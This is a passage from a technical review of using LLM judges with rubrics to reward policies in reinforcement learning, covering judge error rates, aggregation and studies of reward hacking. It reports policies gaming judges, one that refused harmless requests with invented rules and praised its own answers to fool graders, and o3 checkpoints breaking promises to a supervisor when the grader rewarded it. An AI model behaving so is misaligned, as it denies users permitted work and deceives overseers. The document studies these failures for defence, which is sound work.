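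Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the mean of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. A judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%. On the hard set, twelve judges scored from 56% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o) to 85% (o3), with GPT-5.1 at 72% and Gemini 3 Pro at 83%.

These scores don't show how often a judge is wrong in ordinary use, because the test includes only criteria that caused a dispute. The reference marks are also imperfect. Two people who marked a sample of 160 criteria from both sets agreed with the reference marks 85% of the time, so even a perfect judge might score only about 85%. The top score is suspect too, because o3 helped to set the marks. All twelve judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

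The test is more useful for comparing ways of running the same judge. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged one criterion at a time and gave reasons, and 75.5% without reasons. When it judged the whole checklist at once, it scored 70.4% with reasons and 63.4% without. Judging the criteria together lowered the score much more than Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggested. Part of this drop is probably due to selection, because Pan and colleagues kept only criteria that judges had disputed while reading whole checklists.

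The choice of judge also changes how strict the marking is. Three judges marked the same set of responses from one model. When they read the whole checklist at once and gave no reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. Judging one criterion at a time and giving reasons narrowed the range to between 62% and 74%. Every judge the researchers examined had difficulty with criteria about keeping to a role and about format structure, though a program can often check the format instead.

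### False credit and missed credit

A lenient judge and a strict one can be equally accurate but affect training differently. A judge gives false credit when it marks an unmet criterion as met, and it misses credit when it marks a met criterion as unmet. For a criterion that describes a fault, a wrong "yes" lowers the response's reward, so a builder should classify errors by their effect on the reward.

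Let f be the share of unmet criteria that get credit, m the share of met criteria that don't, and p the share of criteria that the responses really meet. Then

accuracy = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − f).

Suppose a lenient judge passes 25% of unmet criteria (f = 0.25) and fails 5% of met ones (m = 0.05), while a strict judge has f = 0.05 and m = 0.25. On responses that meet 80% of their criteria, the lenient judge is 91% accurate and the strict one 79%. On responses that meet only 20%, the lenient judge is 79% accurate and the strict one 91%. Since p, the share of criteria met, usually rises during training, an accuracy figure measured at the start soon goes out of date even if f and m stay the same.

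The two rates also determine how much a policy can learn from random errors. A met criterion gets credit with probability 1 − m and an unmet one with probability f, so on average meeting a criterion raises its mark by

J = 1 − f − m.

J is 0.70 for both judges. GRPO subtracts the group average, and Gupta and Joshi explain that J then scales the learning signal, although dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale again. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing from the criterion, and if J is negative, the policy learns to fail the criterion. Even when errors are random, the type of error matters as well as J. In a code-writing experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors withheld deserved credit and 14.6 when most gave undeserved credit.

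Errors are more dangerous when they depend on a feature of the response. If a judge gives credit whenever a response mentions the right topic, the policy can learn to mention the topic and leave out the substance. Failing to give deserved credit slows learning and can distort it, but it doesn't reward the policy for a fault.

Xie and colleagues found that the written verdicts of their 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave false credit on 33.7% of all science criteria and missed credit on 4.2%. Its probe gave false credit on 6.7% and missed credit on 9.0%. For a question about how stars release energy, one criterion required the response to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The response said only that fusion turns hydrogen into helium. The written verdict gave it credit, but the probe did not.

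A builder can't assume which error a judge will make more often, accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A reward model in another study accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also report the two errors separately in their work on reward hacking.

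The false-credit rate can rise sharply as responses improve. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi cover, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A builder can get some warning of this before training by measuring the judge's false-credit rate on wrong answers from a model stronger than the starting policy.

### Checking the critiques by hand

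A correct mark can rest on a bad reason, as the experiments on training judges with human critiques showed. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, provide a public set of human ratings of judges' critiques. The judges assessed AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, on customer service and data analysis. They assessed one step at a time, without seeing what happened next, and explained any error they found. Three data scientists, who could see the whole run, then decided whether each reported error was real and whether the explanation was right:

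| Judge | Critiques rated | Real error, right reason | Real error, poor reason | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

With more reasoning, the same model was much less likely to report errors that weren't there. Of all the critiques that found a real error, 34% explained it badly, similar to the share of unsound critiques among correct verdicts on chat responses. The paper's abstract lists rates of 88% for finding real errors and 65% for explaining them for its strongest judge, slightly higher than the rates calculated from these counts for any judge.

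The raters looked only at steps that a judge had flagged, so the ratings measure how often a reported error is real, not how many errors the judge missed. This favors cautious judges such as Qwen3, which has the best percentages in the table but found 216 real errors, while GPT-OSS with high reasoning effort found 362. Qwen3 must have missed at least 146. To measure missed errors directly, a builder can insert known faults into good responses and count how many the judge reports.

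Rating the 225 runs took roughly 80 hours, at about 20 minutes for each customer-service run and 30 for each data-analysis run. Critiques of single chat responses should be quicker to rate. Anyone building a chat judge will still need to rate some, because results for agents may not carry over to chat.

### Corrupted labels and distorted scales

The aggregator needs its own tests, because the labels and scores it learns from may both be faulty. Sprejer and colleagues ran such tests with the ten judges and simulated raters described earlier. They first tested faulty labels by replacing a growing share of the raters with distorted versions and refitting the aggregators.

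Random noise of about 3 points per rating lowered R² the least. With 30% of the raters distorted this way, R² stayed above 0.50, compared with nearly 0.58 for clean labels. Raters who were consistently too generous or too harsh, by up to 2 points, did more damage, and raters who squeezed a scale of 0 to 10 into 2 to 8 did the most. With half the raters distorted in either of these two ways, R² fell below 0.40. A plain mean of the judges' scores uses no labels, so these distortions don't affect it.

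Sprejer and colleagues found the opposite when they distorted the judges' scales. They made judges harsher, more generous or more reluctant to give extreme scores, or shifted all their scores up or down, without changing the order of any judge's scores. The plain mean's R² fell by up to 40%, while the fitted aggregators stayed fairly stable and the additive model did best.

A distortion that preserves each judge's order can still change the winner. Suppose an accuracy judge gives response A an 8 and response B a 3, and a style judge gives them 4 and 8. A wins on the plain mean, by 6 to 5.5. If the accuracy judge instead gives higher scores of 9 and 7, B wins by 7.5 to 6.5. An aggregator fitted to the higher scores can make A win again by giving accuracy more than twice the weight of style.

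Fitting the weights can correct a distortion only if it is present in the scores used for fitting. If the judge's provider later updates the model, the old weights will no longer suit its scale. The builder should keep the judge on one version or refit the weights after every change.

R² also exaggerates some of these effects, because it falls even when a distortion leaves the ranking unchanged. A builder who repeats these tests should count how many held-out pairs change order.

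### Bias taken from the labels

Labels can also reflect a preference the builder doesn't want the policy to learn. For example, Gaebler and colleagues found a positive weight on sycophancy for Gemma and replaced it with a penalty.

With a strong penalty, the user's stated opinion affected the trained models' ratings of a text less than it affected the ratings of any existing model in the comparison. Sign constraints, which forbid a positive weight on any undesirable behaviour, would probably set Gemma's weight on flattery to zero. That would remove the reward for flattery without penalising it, so a builder who wants less flattery than the starting model shows would still have to set a negative weight by hand.

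A second experiment tested a bias that the rubric could not express. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. They then corrupted the preference labels by flipping each label that went against the stereotype with probability q, which they raised in steps. At each value of q, they fitted ordinary neural reward models and rubric-based ones, then trained policies on the responses that each reward model scored highest.

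As q rose, the policies' recommendations followed the stereotype more often with the neural reward models but hardly changed with the rubric-based ones. The same happened when the policies recommended films, a task absent from training. Sign constraints made little difference here, which suggests that the rubric itself blocked the bias. Its discrimination item measures the size of any difference in treatment but not which group benefits, so a weight on that item can penalize or reward unequal treatment but can't favour the stereotype over its opposite.

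Other items could still introduce the bias if their scores correlated with stereotyped recommendations. A rubric-based reward also can't learn to favor a good quality that no item measures. Gaebler and colleagues again trained on selected responses and used no reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy optimized for high rewards would learn to exploit the rubric.

A learned judge's rewards can also be compared with established reward models. In one such comparison, on prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rewards fitted for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the established models about as often as those models agreed with one another, and the GPT-OSS reward agreed less often. This check quickly catches a badly wrong fit, but it won't reliably catch a preference for flattery, because the established models may have learned the same preference from their own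 labels.

### Results to have before training begins

A builder should have the following results before the run starts, measured with the same judge version, instructions and output limit that training will use:

- **Error rates on the criteria that matter most.** People should mark responses from the starting policy, and the builder should work out false credit and missed credit separately. With 300 unmet criteria and a false-credit rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 points. With 30 it is about 11.
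- **The share of unreadable outputs.** Xie and colleagues tried an 8-billion-parameter judge from another project on their two test sets, and a program could extract a verdict from only 40% of its outputs.
- **The spread of rewards within groups.** Late in training, the most accurate probe in the same study gave almost identical rewards to all four responses in every group the researchers examined. Responses from the starting policy may not reveal this, so the check needs repeating during the run.
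- **Scores for worthless responses.** These include empty responses, single punctuation marks and stock openings with nothing after them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted such responses 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time.
- **Ratings of a sample of critiques**, together with the share of deliberately inserted faults that the judge found.
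- **The fitted weights, with their signs checked**, and the number of pairs that change order when the builder corrupts some of the labels and refits.
- **A best-of-n trial.** For a few hundred prompts, the reward picks the best of 16 responses from the starting policy, and people compare it with a random one from the same 16. If they don't prefer the reward's choice, the builder should fix the judge or the weights before training a policy on them.

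## How models in training exploit the judge

A judge's error rate can look modest on a test with fixed responses but have a large effect in training, because training reinforces the highest-scoring responses in each group. Suppose a judge wrongly credits 10% of the responses that fail a criterion. If 16 responses all fail and the judge's errors are independent, it has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of crediting at least one. If it credits exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26, so the policy learns most from the response that the judge got wrong.

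Real errors are not fully independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of automatic answer checkers in which errors on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though the shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of this. Correlation makes the judge less likely to wrongly credit at least one response in the group. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the judge would credit all 16 responses or none, and the criterion would give GRPO no training signal.

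A policy can learn to exploit a judge's error only if the error depends on something the policy can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a trigger word. One trigger left the policy with 0.6% accuracy and another with 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy already used it.

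Testing the judge on a fixed set of responses can miss a flaw that training can exploit. If a feature appears in 1% of the starting policy's responses, misjudging it adds at most one percentage point to the judge's error rate on a sample of that policy's responses. But if the judge always rewards the feature, training can spread it to every response.

### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked such errors through whole training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and GRPO used 16 responses per prompt. One judge supplied the training rewards. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policy's responses to test prompts with the same rubrics and instructions, but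 their scores never affected training. Any gap between the training judge's reward and the reference judges' reward therefore came from differing verdicts, not from the rubric or its weights.

To choose the training judges, the researchers compared several candidates with the majority verdict of the reference judges, using responses from the untrained policy:

| Judge | Undeserved credit, medical | Undeserved credit, science | Missed credit, medical | Missed credit, science | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science |
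|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The error figures are shares of all verdicts, so the three numbers for each field add up to 100%, apart from rounding. They understate how often a judge credits a criterion that the response fails. For example, if 70% of the science criteria were unmet, GPT-4o-mini's 19.8% would mean it credited 28% of the unmet ones.

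The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. They compared both, along with the reference judges, with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field, using responses from older models. On an F1 score averaged over met and unmet criteria, GPT-OSS-120B and the reference judges scored about 80 in both fields, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75. Since GPT-OSS-120B matches the experts about as well as the reference judges do, some of its disagreements with the reference judges may not be errors on its part.

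### Measuring exploitation

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had all the judges mark responses to the same 300 test prompts. They called a criterion newly credited if the training judge credited it now but had not done so 25 steps earlier. They counted the new credit as wrong if all three reference judges rejected it. Then

exploitation rate = weight of wrong new credits / weight of all new credits.

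Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three reference judges reject only the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3 out of 10, or 30%. This is a cautious estimate because a criterion counts as exploited only if every reference judge rejects it.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher rewards from the reference judges than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

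The rise in the rate is more informative than its level. A criterion that the policy meets reliably is never newly credited, so new credits contain more mistakes than a judge's verdicts in general. The rate can rise because undeserved credits become more common or because genuine improvements become rarer, and both seem to have happened here. In medicine, the reference judges' reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising.

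Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, declined in the same way. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about 19% of its gain according to the paper's scores, although the paper reports 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The weak judge's policy still finished above its starting score, but the training after step 200, more than half of the run, lowered its score overall. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact turning points are uncertain.

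### What the judges wrongly credited

Across the four main runs, the researchers found 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations for each one and described the mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The ibuprofen question can illustrate them:

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some tablets | Mentions only the rise in blood pressure |
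| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the user should ask a pharmacist | Tells the user to ask a pharmacist but gives no reason |
| Matching the topic but not the claim | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen can weaken some blood pressure tablets | Says that ibuprofen can interact with other medicines |

The judges' most common mistake was giving credit when part of a criterion was missing. Every judge's instructions explicitly prohibited this, with an exception for lists of examples. Marking each criterion in a separate request, a possible remedy, changed agreement by less than 1.5 points on the medical responses with expert marks.

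GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The policy wrote more and more of the loosely relevant text that judges tend to over-credit, and apparently did not discover any single trick. The classification could have missed a trick specific to one subject, though, because GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave the subject out of its descriptions.

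### A correct judge with a faulty rubric

A policy can also exploit the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical policy with the one they had trained using the strong judge. When the three reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the responses without the rubrics, they preferred the original policy's on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show which qualities changed:

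| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics rewarded adding content. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, such as facts and disclaimers, and less than 9% was on avoiding faults. Listing the facts in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. During training, the share of disclaimer criteria that the policy met rose from 26% to 60%, while the share of prohibitions it followed fell from 59% to 53%.

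Longer responses also contained more false claims. As responses to a prompt met more of the criteria for required content, they tended to make more claims, including more false ones, but the share that were false hardly changed. The drop in factual correctness may therefore have come mostly from the larger number of claims.

However, the judges in the comparison without rubrics had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long response with several errors below a short, accurate one. These requirements are sensible for medical advice, but they put a policy that writes long answers at a disadvantage. No people compared the two policies' responses. The 78.4% is therefore stronger evidence of a conflict between two written standards than of what patients or doctors would prefer.

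Using a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, the strong medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation that the other rubrics covered too few faults, although the prompts also differed. Leaving faults out of a rubric is a separate problem from compensation between criteria, because even a rule that fails a response for one fault needs a criterion that covers that fault.

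### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited, or when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time to the reward. Their reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, which was either particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed layout, or praise for the response within the response. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset.

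They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the total reward had pulled away from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. Since any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
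| HealthBench | Particular words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | Never | – |
| Instruction following | Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Fixed layout | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | Blessing phrases | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. A ratio of 0.57 means its odds of appearing in a successful response were a little over half those for an unsuccessful one. Within each dataset, exploitation started later when the odds ratio was lower. This is probably because training spreads a feature of good responses along with whatever makes them good, while a feature of poor responses has to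 make up for their lower scores. With only three points per dataset, the pattern is plausible but not established. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to discover during training.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made exploitation start earlier but did not change the order of the biases. Once exploitation had begun, the frequency of most features rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, because a policy can exploit a bias only as fast as it learns to produce the feature the judge rewards. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

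A pilot run of 200 steps would have revealed only three of the six exploited biases and missed self-praise, which did the most harm. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, and training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The corresponding scores on an instruction-following test were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. But a builder who relied on Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, would have seen no problem. On that benchmark, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following run scored 10.5, slightly higher than the untrained policy's 10.3.

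These biases were more consistent than natural ones, since the second judge added the same bonus whenever the feature was present. A natural bias may be weaker or appear only on some prompts, which would probably make it slower to exploit and harder to notice.

### Fooling the reference judge as well

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit than one that outputs only a score. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the strong training judge above. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges output only a score, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. Each judge then supplied rewards for training policies with 4 to 8 billion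 parameters.

All the policies trained with judges that did not reason learned to exploit them. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric from the reference judge for each prompt raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies still exploited it.

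With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read about 100 responses from one of these policies and found the same deception throughout, which the scores alone would not have revealed. The policy refused harmless requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added a favourable assessment of its own response. The reference judge's instructions already included protections against manipulation, because the researchers had seen such behaviour in earlier experiments. Several rewrites of those instructions also failed to stop it.

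The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses also relied on manipulation, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Policies trained from the other two starting models did not reach such scores, so the effect depends on the starting model. Arena-Hard scores are still weaker evidence for other judge-trained policies because of it, including those described earlier, unless someone has read their responses.

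How the judge learned to reason seems to have mattered. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without having them imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Policies exploited these judges without fooling gpt-oss-120b. Perhaps imitation passes on the larger judge's weaknesses as well as its standards, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge also exploits the large one. If so, a builder who trains a judge on a stronger model's reasoning should not use that model as the only reference judge. Adding another model may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 was also fooled even though it had no part in the training. But both models come from OpenAI, and the experiment doesn't show whether judges from other companies would also have been fooled.

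Tests on fixed responses did little to predict how policies would behave when trained against a judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9), yet the policies trained against them behaved quite differently.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

A policy can learn any of these exploits without representing the judge, because training can make responses that happen to get undeserved credit more common. But a policy might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader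 rewards what the developers want.

The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models beliefs that set the two against each other. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

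gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate of f when leadership prefers it),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Describing only the grader's preference did not work, because models inferred that other people must share it. The researchers checked the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It usually identified the right one, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader.

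They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and even fictional EU laws. Their choices changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

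The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents said:

| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

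The gap between the two conditions is about 0.7 on the logit scale for the early model and 4.2 for the late one. The late model already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader would reward honesty, and that honesty is a poor basis for trusting it when the grader changes or is absent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

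Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's preference. In a coding test, the average shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to exploit its tests. The shifts were smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 2 and 15 points.

It is not clear how far this applies to judges that score principles, because most of the evidence comes from coding, where it is often obvious what the tests will check. The effect also did not replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model and its training, and is not an automatic result of using a grader.

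### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues argue that following the grader earns high rewards in almost any environment, so more reinforcement learning should make it more common. *Physics of RL* explores a related idea with a mathematical toy model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

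*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies how training pressures make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could help test arguments like these, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

More varied training might favour reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced by 100 updates if there are 10 kinds, but by only 5 if there are 200. A strategy of working out what the judge rewards can be reinforced by all 1,000 in either case. Adding more kinds of prompt could therefore suppress narrow tricks, such as a stock phrase that earns undeserved high scores on medical questions, without weakening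 the general strategy.

Trying to do what the user and the developers want is as general a strategy as following the judge, so the same count applies to it. If the judge were always right, both strategies would earn the same rewards and the count could not favour either. But where the judge gives undeserved credit or the rubric omits a fault, the policy that follows the judge earns more.

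## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

When a judge gives undeserved credit, the training reward can rise whether or not the responses improve. In all four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the training judge's reward peaked at or very near the last checkpoint, so a builder watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop earlier. A builder also needs measurements that are not used in the reward, and saved checkpoints to go back to.

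### A second judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered separate test prompts with their own rubrics, and both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers. The researchers tracked four quantities:

- the gold score, which is the stronger judge's score and their best estimate of quality;
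- the proxy–gold gap, which is the training judge's score minus the gold score;
- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects;
- the in-domain reward, which is the training judge's score on the training prompts with the full rubric.

When all criteria have equal weight, the gap is the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the stronger judge credits. At step 600 of the largest medical run, the gap was 41.5% − 2.5% = 39.0%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap, so the overclaim fraction measures undeserved credit more directly. The in-domain reward helps the builder evaluate a remedy, because a remedy that merely slows training will also lower this reward.

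In the medicine run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same test prompts kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Both runs looked successful by in-domain reward, which averaged 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science over the last 200 steps.

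The stronger judge may be too harsh or too lenient, but a constant bias can't produce this pattern. If Q is the true quality at a given step, the two scores are

proxy = Q + b₁ and gold = Q + b₂.

As long as b₁ and b₂ stay the same, both scores rise and fall with Q, and the gap between them doesn't change. If the scores move in opposite directions, at least one bias must be changing. A widening gap is weaker evidence of a changing bias when both scores are still rising, since one judge may use more of the scale than the other.

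The curves don't show which bias is changing. If the stronger judge penalizes long answers and the policy's answers keep getting longer, the gold score can fall without any loss of quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also looked at the responses. Late in training, the policy without any remedy produced mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every response hit the length limit. A builder can find out whether quality fell by having people compare responses from before and after the peak.

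Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers used it only for periodic tests. If a run scores 1,024 responses per step, or 20,480 between tests, then scoring 300 test responses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs as much as 6,000 training judgments and adds about 29% to the cost of judging.

A second judge with the same rubric can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical experiment described earlier, the reference judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original policy when they didn't. The builder should therefore run some comparisons without the rubric. A policy can also learn to fool the second judge, as the policy that justified refusals with invented rules did, so a person has to read a sample of responses.

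### A signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how likely the policy is to write the same text with and without the rubric in view. At each checkpoint:

1. The policy answers 300 test prompts ten times each, with the rubric in its instructions.
2. For each answer, the builder computes the average log-probability per token that the policy gives it with the rubric in view.
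3. The builder repeats the calculation for the same text with only the user's prompt in view.
4. The gap is the second average minus the first, averaged over all answers:

Δ = mean(log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it).

Suppose an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. Then Δ is −0.4, so the rubric makes a typical token about 1.5 times as likely (e^0.4). If the figure without the rubric later rises to −0.7, Δ rises to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write what it would write with the rubric, even when it can't see the rubric.

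This is useful because the answers written with the rubric in view were good from the start. The reference judges scored them 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science throughout the two weak-judge runs. The policies never came close to those scores without the rubric. A rise in Δ therefore meant the policy was approaching a good, stable target.

In the four main runs, Δ correlated with the reference judges' reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward in every run, which is a wide margin in runs of about 475 steps, but the reward changes slowly near its peak. For three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13 points of reference reward out of 100, while choosing the checkpoint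 with the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

Each measurement requires 3,000 generated answers and a second pass over them, but no judge. The builder needs the policy's log-probabilities, which are always available for a model in training. Response length would take even less compute to track, but it is less informative because it can also grow while the policy is improving. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong judge, though the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench until late in the run.

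Δ can't reveal a bad rubric, because its target is whatever the policy writes when following that rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, Δ kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original policy. Δ also doesn't show which criterion the policy is exploiting. All the runs used Qwen2.5 models, so a builder using another model should check Δ against a second judge at a few checkpoints before relying on it.

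### Auditing the training log

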